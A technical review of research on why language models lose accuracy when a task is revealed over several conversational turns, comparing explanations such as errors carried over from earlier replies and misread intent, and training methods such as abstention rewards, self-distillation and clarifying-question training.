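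A planted solution shows how much damage a bad reply can do, but not how often models write one. Lin and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in ordinary SHARDED conversations with neutral acknowledgements, which moved Qwen3-8B's next-token predictions closer to those it makes on FULL. Their prompt to reset before answering raised the model's maths score from 65.9 to 72.8, closing just over a quarter of the gap to FULL.

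Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, attribute a much larger share of failures to earlier replies. They used GPT-4o to classify the causes of errors in failed conversations, and it traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies. They also used GPT-4o to rate how closely each final answer resembled the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally strong whether the conversation succeeded or failed. This suggests that models build on their previous reply whether or not it is good.

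The finding about resemblance is more convincing than the 70–90% figure. A model that made a mistake in an earlier reply might have failed even without it. When Li and colleagues removed every earlier reply, about half of the failed conversations still failed. They used different models, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but GPT-4o's verdicts probably overstate how many failures a history without mistakes would prevent.

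Some researchers look for the cause in attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier parts of its input as it writes. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that attention to the model's own replies grows as a task goes on, while attention to the user's input stays about the same. This is weak evidence that old replies gradually outweigh the user's input, because a model can attend to text without being harmed by it. Li and colleagues found that the amount of attention Qwen3-14B gave a reply didn't indicate whether removing that reply helped or made no difference.

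### When old replies are worth keeping

Shards never refer to the model's earlier replies, although real users often do. Results on SHARDED can therefore make deleting those replies look safer than it is.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested both settings in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* On 103 sharded maths problems, leaving out the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the conversations that improved, the model had invented a detail and kept using it, or had carried flawed reasoning from one reply to the next until it wrongly concluded the problem was impossible.

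They then took 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from WildChat and ShareLM, a second public collection of chats. Four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better. Replacing old replies with a placeholder made the new replies from Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 worse. In one conversation, the user had asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working." A model can't identify that reference without seeing the list it gave earlier.

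One-sentence summaries of the old replies worked much better. For three of the four models, the judge rated replies written from summaries about as highly as replies written from the full history, or higher. A summary records, for example, that the model gave the user some code, but doesn't include the code for the model to copy. About 36% of the later messages were new requests that needed no history, which also helps explain why the models could do without much of the history.

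Huang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check how often GPT-5.2 carried errors and habits over from one reply to the next in such chats. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 104 of 729 replies, or 14.3%. In one example, a user asks for code that uses UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asks for t-SNE, a similar method. GPT-5.2 copies a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code and introduces a bug.

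Huang and colleagues then replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories still had the problem. They take this as evidence that the content of the old replies matters, not their length. But the result was nearly guaranteed, since a model can't carry over an error that is no longer in its input. The length control by Li and colleagues is a better test because it measures whether the final answer is right.

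Ideally, an application would delete only the replies that make later answers worse. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to decide, message by message, whether the model should see its old replies. It kept over 99% of the performance of full history while using 87% of the tokens, so it saved tokens but did not improve quality. The classifier only weakly predicted which version the judge would prefer.

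### Does the model misread the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different explanation. They argue that models remain perfectly able to do the tasks but fail to work out what the user wants. They split performance into two parts:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over every possible intention I

Here C is the conversation so far and R is a response. P(I | C) is the probability that the model assigns to each intention given the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability that it produces the response given that intention. Suppose that at the end of the snowball problem, the model assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the melting included and 40% to the user not wanting it. If it solves the melting version correctly 95% of the time, and the other version always gives the wrong answer, it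 will be right 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the time. Of the 43 percentage points lost, 40 come from misreading the user and 3 from mistakes in solving the melting version.

Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training can't solve this problem on their own. Users leave things out, so the same words can express several intentions. When the conversation doesn't settle which one is right, the model defaults to what an average user would mean. A larger model predicts the average user's intention more accurately, but it still has no information about what this particular user means.

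Their remedy is a second language model, the mediator, which reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers that request. The mediator follows a short list of rules that another model writes by comparing failed SHARDED conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks. Five examples per task are enough, and nobody changes any model's weights. The results, averaged over the four right-or-wrong tasks, were:

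| Model | FULL | SHARDED | With mediator | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's FULL average, but its four task scores average 91.1. The difference hardly affects the result.

Two simpler aids raised GPT-4o-mini's score only slightly. Summarising the conversation raised it from 53.6 to 54.7, and Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from a conversation and looks them up later, raised it to 56.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model retains the facts but fails to identify how the user wants them applied.

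The mediator clearly works, but the theory behind it has serious problems. The theory is that the conversation lacks information the model needs. This is true in the early turns, when the model has to guess about the melting. By the last turn, though, the user has revealed every shard, and models do almost as well on a list of those shards as on the original instruction. The mediator doesn't ask the user anything either, and its rules are general advice about rewriting, so every fact about Jay's snowballs in its request must come from the conversation that the assistant failed on. Missing information therefore can't explain why the final answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues nearly concede this when they write that the model "usually has access to the raw information".

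The formula also rules out the competing explanation by assumption. By the rules of probability, its first part should be P(R | I, C), the probability of a response given both the intention and the conversation. Replacing this with P(R | I) assumes that once the model knows what the user wants, nothing else in the conversation affects how well it does the task. Lin and colleagues found a counterexample when they planted wrong solutions in the conversation. Accuracy fell from 90.2 to 33.0, even though the complete problem left no real doubt about what the user wanted.

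The mediator's results don't distinguish between the two explanations either. The assistant sees only the rewritten request, so the mediator both clarifies the user's intention and hides the old replies. One of the rules the system wrote for itself even tells the mediator to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. A fairer test would give the assistant the user's messages as a plain list, with no interpretation. CONCAT is close to that test, and GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 on it in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, about 10 points more than it scored with the mediator. The two scores come from different papers, but the model's FULL scores in those papers are almost identical. The comparison still isn't perfect, because CONCAT uses the original shards instead of the simulated user's paraphrases and tells the model to take every item into account. GPT-4o-mini scored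 only 66.5 on RECAP, which leaves the old replies in place, and this also suggests that hiding them helps.

The claim that scale doesn't help rests partly on a misreading. Liu and colleagues re-examine the scores from Laban and colleagues and report that performance degrades by about 60% for every model, whatever its size. That figure matches the share of the FULL score that models kept, which averaged 61%, so the average loss was 39%. Strong models did keep about the same share as weak ones, but the share still varied from 50.5% to 66.1% between models, and far more between tasks. Training has also closed much of the gap in small models, including the Qwen2.5-7B model that Zheng and colleagues tested. This shouldn't be possible if the gap comes from information that the model never receives.

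The benchmark is also poorly suited to testing a theory about differences between users. One language model with one prompt plays every user, so the mediator can't learn personal habits, only how this simulated user behaves. One of its rules is to treat a user who hasn't explicitly approved the last solution as dissatisfied with it. That works for SHARDED, where the user never complains, but it could be wrong for people who move on when they are happy.

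A weaker version of the idea is still plausible. A model may have all the facts but misunderstand what a new message is for. If it answers "three hours" and the user replies that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the model could assume that the user has accepted the answer and is commenting on it, when the user is adding to the problem. That would be a failure of interpretation, as Liu and colleagues say. But the model would be misinterpreting text it already has, and better training could plausibly fix that. This version also overlaps with the first explanation, because the model could not make this mistake without its old answer.

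### How much comes from rewording the task

Sharding changes the wording of a task as well as its timing. In the original experiment, rewording lowered scores only slightly, with CONCAT at 95.1% of FULL. Lin and colleagues found much the same for Qwen3-8B on maths problems, keeping the shards in the same order in CONCAT and SHARDED. The model scored 90.2 on FULL, 87.4 on CONCAT and 65.9 on SHARDED, so rewording accounts for about 12% of the drop from FULL to SHARDED.

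Rewording matters far more when the user's words also serve as a search query. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model. They sharded 750 multi-hop questions, which require linking two or more facts, and ran about 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven search methods. In a typical shard, something "was created by whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire", and later shards may refer back to "that person" or "that film".

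They scored answers by F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. This table splits the loss in two, using a scale of 0 to 100. A negative number means that the score improved:

| Search method | FULL score | Loss from FULL to CONCAT | Loss from CONCAT to SHARDED | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 36.5 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
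| Dense | 45.4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| RAPTOR | 46.4 | 8.1 | −2.2 | 5.8 |
| HippoRAG2 | 50.6 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 45.6 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| LightRAG | 36.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| ToG-2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| No search | 23.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Across the seven search methods, rewording lowers performance by 5.8 points on average, and spreading the question over several turns then raises it by 0.6. BM25, which matches keywords, drops the most with rewording. It found 45.6% of the needed passages with the original question, but only 18.6% with the list of shards. HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 drop much less. They first use a language model to pick out the names or keywords in the question, and those stay largely the same when the wording changes.

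Rewording accounts for 2.5 of the 4 points lost even without any search. Much of that loss may come from small models. The largest model in each family kept 94.3% of its FULL score on CONCAT, close to the share in the original experiment.

The CONCAT-to-SHARDED column understates how much spreading a question over several turns hurts performance, because a SHARDED conversation gets a new search after every message as well as the extra attempts at an answer. A CONCAT conversation gets only one search. The extra searches help BM25 most. Over a whole SHARDED conversation, it found 35.3% of the passages it needed, nearly twice as many as on CONCAT.

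To separate searching from answering, Handa and Azad compared FULL and SHARDED answers only in cases where the system found every supporting passage in both settings. The SHARDED answers still scored 11.6 points lower. They conclude that models have trouble combining evidence from different turns. The system's design may also explain part of the gap. At each turn the model receives the conversation and the passages from the latest search, but not the passages from earlier searches. If a search finds a useful passage in the second turn and later searches don't, the model in the fourth turn has only what it wrote about that passage. Blanking out old replies in a system like this would therefore remove evidence as well as mistakes.

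The losses also varied a lot between models. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores on both FULL and SHARDED but still lost 5.4 points, while Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost only 0.7. This spread is hard to reconcile with the fixed penalty that Liu and colleagues propose for all models. Although Gemma's average score barely fell, its unreliability nearly doubled.

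## Training a model to hold back and then answer

If a model's early guesses cause errors later, one remedy is to train it to abstain (decline to answer) while facts are missing and to answer once it has them. The model must learn to do both, because one that still abstains after the last shard scores zero on SHARDED.

### Rewards for waiting and for answering

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, reward both halves with reinforcement learning. Their method, RLAAR, has the model work through a whole simulated conversation and write its own reply after each shard. Only the last reply earns a reward:

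- In about 90% of conversations, the user reveals every shard. The last reply scores 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- In the other 10%, the user stops before revealing everything. The last reply scores 1 if it contains the word "Abstain" and 0 otherwise.

Training scores only the final result of a conversation, not the replies along the way. If early guesses tend to lead to wrong answers, the model should learn to make them less often.

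RLAAR uses GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, in this case four. Suppose the user stops after the fourth snowball shard. One attempt ends with "Abstain" and three end with "three hours", so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO adjusts these to about +1.7 for abstaining and −0.6 for each guess, so training makes abstaining more likely. If the user then reveals the melting rate, "five hours" scores 1 and "Abstain" scores 0.

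The reward in RLAAR doesn't depend on what the model asks. "Abstain" on its own gets the same reward as "Do any of the snowballs melt? Abstain", so RLAAR teaches a model when to wait but not what to ask.

### Lengthening the conversations

Long conversations are hard to learn from at first. If all four attempts end in a wrong answer, they all score 0, and GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce. RLAAR therefore uses a curriculum, meaning that training starts with easy cases and moves on to harder ones:

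1. The model practises on complete problems in a single turn. Its average reward over five training steps becomes the baseline.
2. It moves to problems in two shards. When its average reward reaches 80% of the baseline, it moves to three shards, and so on up to five. With a baseline of 0.90, it has to reach 0.72 each time.
3. After passing the five-shard level, it trains for up to 100 more steps on conversations of random length, from one shard to five.

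Li and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 programming problems, then tested them on Math, Code, Database and Actions. Database and Actions measure how well the training carries over to tasks the models weren't trained on.

They report two scores:

LiC Score = 100 × accuracy on SHARDED / accuracy on CONCAT

Abstain Score = 100 × incomplete conversations in which the model declines to answer / all incomplete conversations

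GPT-4o classifies each reply as declining or not, so an untrained model that never writes "Abstain" can still get credit for declining. On 100 maths examples, its labels matched human labels for 92% of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's replies and 97% of the trained version's.

The results for Qwen3-8B before and after training were:

| Task | CONCAT | SHARDED | LiC Score | Abstain Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
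| Math | 88.4 → 87.2 | 72.8 → 82.2 | 82.4 → 94.3 | 39.1 → 80.8 |
| Code | 60.0 → 63.2 | 35.0 → 44.8 | 58.3 → 70.9 | 28.9 → 72.3 |
| Database | 76.0 → 77.6 | 46.1 → 63.2 | 60.6 → 81.4 | 31.1 → 69.7 |
| Actions | 99.0 → 97.4 | 48.5 → 52.3 | 49.0 → 53.7 | 34.7 → 69.7 |

The average LiC Score rose from 62.6 to 75.1. This ratio can also rise when CONCAT accuracy falls, but CONCAT accuracy barely changed. Qwen2.5-7B improved more, from 54.6 to 76.4. Supervised fine-tuning on replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, didn't work. It left Qwen3-8B with a LiC Score of 62.7, which is unsurprising given that Gemini's own score was 56.6.

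In one logged problem, the model has to work out how many vines Steve needs to supply himself and his girlfriend with cherry tomatoes. He eats six tomatoes a day, twice as many as she does, and each vine produces three a week. An untrained model assumed in its first reply that Steve wanted ten plants, and its final answer was ten vines. The RLAAR model abstained until the last shard and then gave the right answer, 21.

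Holding back isn't enough to raise accuracy much on every task. The results are weakest on Actions, where Qwen3-8B learned to hold back in about 70% of incomplete conversations, but its SHARDED accuracy rose by less than four points.

### Too much waiting

Li and colleagues also varied the share of training conversations that stopped early, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

| Share that stopped early | LiC Score | Abstain Score |
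|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8 | 23.0 |
| 0% | 64.3 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 69.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 72.8 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 80.3 |
| 50% | 27.4 | 92.8 |

With no reward for waiting, the model abstained even less than before training, because only an answer could earn anything. Its LiC Score still rose by 5.5 points, so practice with multi-turn conversations helps on its own. (The 71.9 may be about 1.5 points too high, since the Database accuracies in the paper imply a LiC Score of 86.2 on that task, not the printed 92.5.)

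When half of RLAAR's training conversations were incomplete, the model abstained from nearly everything, and its LiC Score fell to less than half the untrained model's. In an incomplete conversation, the single word "Abstain" always earns the reward. Answering correctly is harder, so the model learns to abstain first. An even mix might do less harm if the user eventually supplied the missing facts, but in RLAAR's incomplete conversations the user never does. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trains small models on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems and judges them on whether they solve each problem after any clarification they need.

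The evidence for the curriculum is less clear. Qwen3-1.7B's LiC Score was 71.9 with the curriculum and 63.2 without it. But a model that moved up a level after reaching only 60% of the baseline scored 40.9, much worse than the model with no curriculum, although both finished on the same random mix. Li and colleagues suggest that this model moved up too fast to learn much. That doesn't explain why it did worse than a model that skipped the levels, and some of the difference may be chance.

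### Found in Conversation: learning to defer

*Found in Conversation* trains the model with examples, and then with the model's own single-turn answers, instead of rewards. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on maths conversations. GPT-4o splits each problem into shards, and GPT-4o-mini writes a reply to every shard except the last. These replies defer the answer, and about 45% are questions and 55% are statements.

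The early deferrals are general, because the question "How long until Jay is ready?" gives no hint that melting matters. Later ones may ask for a specific fact, such as whether any snowballs melt, but only if GPT-4o-mini confirms that an unrevealed shard contains it. Each example ends with a correct answer that the model itself gave to the CONCAT prompt, or with the dataset's solution for the few problems the model never solved.

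After this fine-tuning stage, the model defers too much. *Found in Conversation* gives no rate of over-deferral for the fine-tuned model, so the main evidence is its accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to only 55.6% on SHARDED, well short of its 71.5% on CONCAT. The researchers attribute the over-deferral to training on fixed example replies that the model didn't write. The ratio of deferrals to answers may also contribute, as in RLAAR, since a five-shard example contains four deferrals and one answer.

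### Found in Conversation: the model as its own teacher

The second stage uses distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. The teacher here is the original model, frozen and shown all the shards at once. Distillation usually uses a stronger model as the teacher, but strong models also get lost in conversation. The student sees one shard per turn. It is the same original model with a small set of extra weights, which continue training from their values at the end of the first stage. The method is called view-asymmetric self-distillation because the teacher and student get the same facts in different layouts.

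Each training step works as follows:

1. The student goes through a sharded problem and writes its own reply to every shard except the last.
2. The teacher reads the CONCAT prompt and writes an answer.
3. Both models go through the teacher's answer token by token, and each gives its probabilities for the next token. The teacher's input is the CONCAT prompt. The student's input is the whole conversation, including its own replies.
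4. Training adjusts the student's extra weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the answer. For one token it is

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Here p is the teacher's probability for a possible next token and q is the student's, and each sum runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two models assign the same probabilities and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

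Suppose the teacher's answer to the snowball problem begins "Each hour Jay gains". The teacher gives "12" a probability of 0.9 as the next word and "20" a probability of 0.1. The student, which replied "three hours" earlier in the conversation, gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The midpoints are 0.65 and 0.35, and the divergence is about 0.15. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.01. This training corrects the student at the exact word where its earlier answer makes a mistake more likely, whereas RLAAR gives one score for a whole conversation.

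This loss covers only the final answer. The student's earlier replies are part of its input, but this stage doesn't train it on them directly. Lin and colleagues, who independently developed a similar method, explain that matching the teacher in the middle of the conversation would penalise reasonable replies to partial information, because the teacher has seen shards that the user hasn't yet revealed to the student.

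### How much of the gap closed

The team tested five models on 103 maths problems, with ten conversations per problem. In this table, the single-turn score is the original model's accuracy on CONCAT:

| Model | CONCAT | SHARDED | Share of single-turn score reached | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 → 72.3 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 100% | 100% |
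| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 → 82.6 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 93% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 → 77.8 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 94% | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 → 88.0 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 92% | 75% |

These gains are far too large to be due to chance, since the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is at least 13.5 points for every model. The differences between models are less certain, because the intervals for the two Llama models extend down to 92% and 93% of the single-turn score.

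Llama 3.2 3B gained on SHARDED, but its CONCAT score fell by 7.6 points and its score on the original prompts by 4.2. Its SHARDED score therefore matches a single-turn performance that is worse than before training. OLMo lost 4.4 points on CONCAT, and the other three models changed by at most 2.4. All these figures come from maths problems, so they don't show whether a trained model would ask needless questions when someone makes an ordinary, complete request.

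Four of the models also used between 17% and 33% fewer tokens per conversation, while Llama 3.2 3B used about the same number. The four used fewer tokens because they wrote brief deferrals instead of long answers full of invented numbers, not because the conversations had fewer turns.

Some of the gain comes from answering more often at the end, which is surprising for a method that teaches the model to wait. The original Llama 3.1 8B gave no answer after the last shard in 22.2% of conversations, and the trained version did so in 3.3%. That change could account for up to 18.9 points of its 27-point gain. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell only from 5.0% to 0.9%, which could account for at most 4.1 points of its 19.8-point gain. Most of that gain must have come from better answers.

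### Which parts of the training matter

The ablations, which add the parts of the method one at a time, used Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Accuracy on SHARDED |
|---|---|
| None | 44.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then self-distillation after prewritten deferrals | 60.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then self-distillation after the student's own replies | 71.7 |

The last step, replacing prewritten deferrals with the student's own replies, is the largest. The student then practises answering after the kind of conversation it will produce, including its mistakes, rather than after a clean one that someone else wrote.

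GPT-4o-mini wrote the deferrals, so the trained models might have learned the skill from it. To check, the team had Llama 3.1 8B write its own deferrals and left out the problems that needed the dataset's solution. Accuracy was 70.1%, close to the standard version's 71.7%. Ordinary distillation from a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, lowered Llama 3.2 3B's score from 39.2% to 30.7%. These results are good evidence that the models could already solve the problems and that training got them to do so in conversation. They also count against the claim by Liu and colleagues that better training can't close the gap.

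Prompts aimed at the same behaviour did much worse. The team tried a system prompt that forbade guessing but told the model to answer as soon as it could, and another that made it start each reply by stating whether it was ready. They also tried a separate judge that allowed an answer only when it thought the facts were complete:

| Model | No change | Rule against guessing | Readiness check | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Same model as judge | *Found in Conversation* training |
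|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 28.5 | 30.7 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 | 4.4 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 54.1 | 51.6 | 45.6 | 37.7 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.4 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 37.9 | 30.0 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.2 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 82.4 |

Both prompts helped the two largest models, by up to seven points, and hurt the other three. Larger models may follow such an instruction better, so prompting could help today's strongest models more than it helped the models in this table. The 4.4% for Llama 3.1 8B probably means the model, acting as its own judge, almost never decided it had enough information. Blocking early answers also removes lucky guesses, which SHARDED counts as correct.

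### Transfer to databases and software commands

The maths-trained models needed a little more fine-tuning for other tasks. The researchers used 96 to 201 examples for Database and 45 to 67 for Actions, and trained only on the final answers. The models kept whatever they had learned from maths about deferring. SHARDED scores rose by 26 to 44 points on Database and by 38 to 59 on Actions.

Those gains overstate how much the maths training transferred to other tasks. Phi-4 rose from 29.9% to 89.0% on Actions, well above the 67.3% that the original model scored on CONCAT. *Found in Conversation* attributes this to the extra fine-tuning, which taught the strict command format that the original Phi-4 often broke. The original models were not given the same fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the maths training.

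Lin and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training on maths alone. In their distillation method, the student model writes the final answer itself, and a frozen copy that has read the original prompt supplies the target probabilities. Qwen3-8B's SHARDED score on maths rose from 66.0 to 82.5, while its score on the original prompts did not change. Its average on five other tasks rose from 36.8 to 49.7. Plain fine-tuning on the same conversations raised that average to 46.0 but did not improve the maths score. Much of the gain on the other tasks therefore seems to need only examples of good final answers, while the maths gain depends on distillation.

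Their method has no first stage that teaches the model to defer, which may make it less effective for some models. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 6.8 points on maths, from 46.6 to 53.4, compared with 27 points in *Found in Conversation*. The loss and the training data also differ, so the missing stage is only one possible reason for the smaller gain.

When Lin and colleagues planted a wrong solution in the conversation, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 89.3, compared with 33.0 for the untrained model. The trained model had learned to disregard a bad earlier answer, which is useful whenever it fails to hold back.

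### MAIGO: teaching from a cleaned history

MAIGO, Zheng and colleagues' method, also trains the replies in the middle of the conversation. The student again generates its own replies, and a slowly updated copy of the same model serves as the teacher. For a middle reply, the teacher is given the user's messages so far but none of the student's earlier replies, so it has no more information about the task than the student and can't copy the student's earlier mistakes. For the final answer, the teacher is given all the user's messages and a restatement of the complete task. One training step in five uses the original single prompt, to preserve the model's single-turn ability.

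Averaged over Math, Actions, Database and Code, Qwen2.5-7B's SHARDED accuracy rose from 52.8 to 66.1, while its FULL accuracy fell from 79.3 to 78.6. Without the training on middle replies, SHARDED accuracy was 4.5 points lower. The test sets, which included 1,319 maths problems, were much larger than those of *Found in Conversation*. However, a different model simulated the user, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

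A model trained with MAIGO may still guess, and the training does more to help it recover from a guess than to prevent one. In one conversation, a user asks for a company's net profit margin but gives only its income. The trained model writes a command with an invented revenue of $500,000, then changes it to $100,000 when the user supplies the real figure. The untrained model doesn't use the later numbers and gets the task wrong.

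### Corrections and less helpful users

Chen and colleagues point out that waiting can't help when a user makes a complete request containing a mistake and corrects it later, because the model has no missing fact to wait for. Their method rewards the final answer for being correct and adds a smaller reward if the original model would have been likely to write that answer when given all the facts in one prompt. On maths problems with such corrections, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 66.9% to 82.2%. Rewarding correctness alone raised it slightly more, to 83.6%.

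Their method, which does not teach the model to abstain, gave the same model an average LiC Score of 74.4 on ordinary sharded tasks, against 76.4 for RLAAR. Adding an instruction to abstain raised the score to 77.3. Training a model to wait can therefore close much of the gap, but training it to drop an earlier answer works about as well on this benchmark.

*Found in Conversation* includes a small test of corrections, in which the simulated user first gave false values and later retracted them. The test used 200 conversations about 20 problems. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without false values. This is a milder test than the one Chen and colleagues describe, because a model still waiting for other facts may not have committed to an answer.

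In the SHARDED tests, the simulated user volunteers facts without being asked, so a model can score well just by waiting. *Found in Conversation* reports that GPT-4o-mini's deferrals add requests for the specific missing detail, but that in the test with self-written deferrals, replacing them lowered the score by only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error. With a user who answers only what the model asks, a model that didn't make those requests might never get the melting rate.

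## Action-based contrastive self-training: learning when to ask from paired replies

When a user doesn't volunteer the melting rate, a model has to notice that it is missing, ask for it and use the reply. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen and colleagues trained a model to do this using a method called action-based contrastive self-training (ACT). The paper first appeared in 2024, and a revised version with different baselines was published at ICLR in 2025.

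ACT treats each of the assistant's replies as one of two actions, CLARIFY or ANSWER. It trains the model on preference pairs, where one reply takes the right action for that turn and the other takes the wrong one. During training, the model's own reply replaces one of the two in each pair. The model writes a question or an answer without stating which action it is taking.

### A table question with a detail missing

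The main test is PACIFIC, the set of questions about company finances that Su and Healey also used. Annotators with a background in finance made it by turning the self-contained questions of an older dataset into conversations (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022). To make a question ambiguous, they left out one detail, such as the year or the region, and a second annotator then wrote a clarifying question asking for it. The dataset has 2,757 conversations with 19,008 assistant replies, 13% of which are clarifying questions.

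One conversation is about this table, in millions of dollars:

| Recorded investment | Americas | EMEA | Asia Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease receivables | 3,419 | 1,186 | 963 |
| Loan receivables | 6,726 | 3,901 | 2,395 |

In the simplified version that Chen and colleagues use, the user asks for the recorded investment for the Americas. That could mean the lease figure, the loan figure, both, or their average. The right action is CLARIFY, and the annotator replies by asking what kind of recorded investment the user means. This user wants the lease figure, so the correct final answer is $3,419 million.

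### Building the starting pairs

For each turn, ACT uses the annotator's reply as the preferred reply. It then instructs a larger model, Gemini Ultra, to write the rejected reply by taking the opposite action. In the table example, the annotator asked a question, so Gemini Ultra has to answer. Suppose it writes "$6,726".

When a question is clear, the correct answer is the winner, and Gemini writes a needless clarifying question as the loser. The pairs therefore discourage asking too often as well as too rarely. ACT's data also includes good questions from the start, which avoids a problem that GRPO has with a model that never asks.

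### The training loop

Ordinary DPO would train on these pairs as they are. ACT changes each pair before using it:

1. The current model writes a reply to the prompt, which contains the table, the conversation so far and the user's latest question.
2. Gemini Ultra, prompted with ten examples, classifies the reply as CLARIFY or ANSWER.
3. If the action is wrong, the reply replaces the loser.
4. If the action is right, the conversation continues. A user simulator, also Gemini Ultra, answers any question on the basis of a summary of what the user wants to know. The model keeps replying until it gives an answer.
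5. A scoring rule compares that answer with the correct one. If they are close enough, the whole trajectory replaces the winner. If not, it replaces the loser.
6. DPO updates the model on the new pair.

The table question can go three ways:

| What the current model does | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "$3,419" straight away | The annotator's question | "$3,419" |
| Asks which kind, hears "lease receivables", answers "$3,419" | The whole exchange | Gemini's "$6,726" |
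| Asks which kind, hears "lease receivables", answers "$6,726" | The annotator's question | The whole exchange |

In the first row, the guess is what the user wanted, but ACT still labels it the losing reply. This is reasonable because the model had no evidence of what the user meant, and the same guess would fail with a user who meant loans. ACT teaches this with a single label, which therefore has to be right, whereas GRPO would teach it only through interactions with many users.

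In the third row, DPO lowers the probability of the whole losing exchange, including the model's question, even though the question was fine. The winner is a similar question, which should limit the damage.

The update uses the standard DPO loss. The team got its best PACIFIC results with β at 0.01, a low value that lets a pair keep changing the model even after the model has moved far from its frozen copy.

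Chen and colleagues call ACT "quasi-online" because the current model generates only one side of each pair. If it generated both, the two replies would often take the same action, and the model would learn nothing from the pair about when to ask.

### Results on PACIFIC

The main experiments use Zephyr 7B, a 2023 chat model based on Mistral 7B. The team trained it on 50, 100 or 250 PACIFIC conversations to simulate the situation of a developer with little data. The largest set contains 1,923 training examples, one per turn.

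They measured the choice of action with macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for CLARIFY and ANSWER. Accuracy would be misleading because 320 of the 1,982 turns in PACIFIC's validation set call for a question, so a model that never asks is right 84% of the time. Its macro F1 is only 46, the average of 91 for ANSWER and 0 for CLARIFY.

Post-clarification F1 measures how well the final answer matches the correct one in conversations where the model asked something. The last column of the table gives the same score for all final answers, whether or not the model asked. The DPO rows come from the 2024 version of the paper:

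| Conversations | Training | Macro F1 | Post-clarification F1 | F1 of all final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SFT | 69.0 | 43.5 | 61.3 |
| 50 | DPO | 59.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| 50 | ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 100 | SFT | 82.3 | 49.9 | 60.3 |
| 100 | DPO | 61.3 | 39.7 | 31.5 |
| 100 | ACT | 86.0 | 57.4 | 62.0 |
| 250 | SFT | 86.9 | 56.7 | 63.3 |
| 250 | DPO | 87.7 | 57.4 | 62.5 |
| 250 | ACT | 89.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 |

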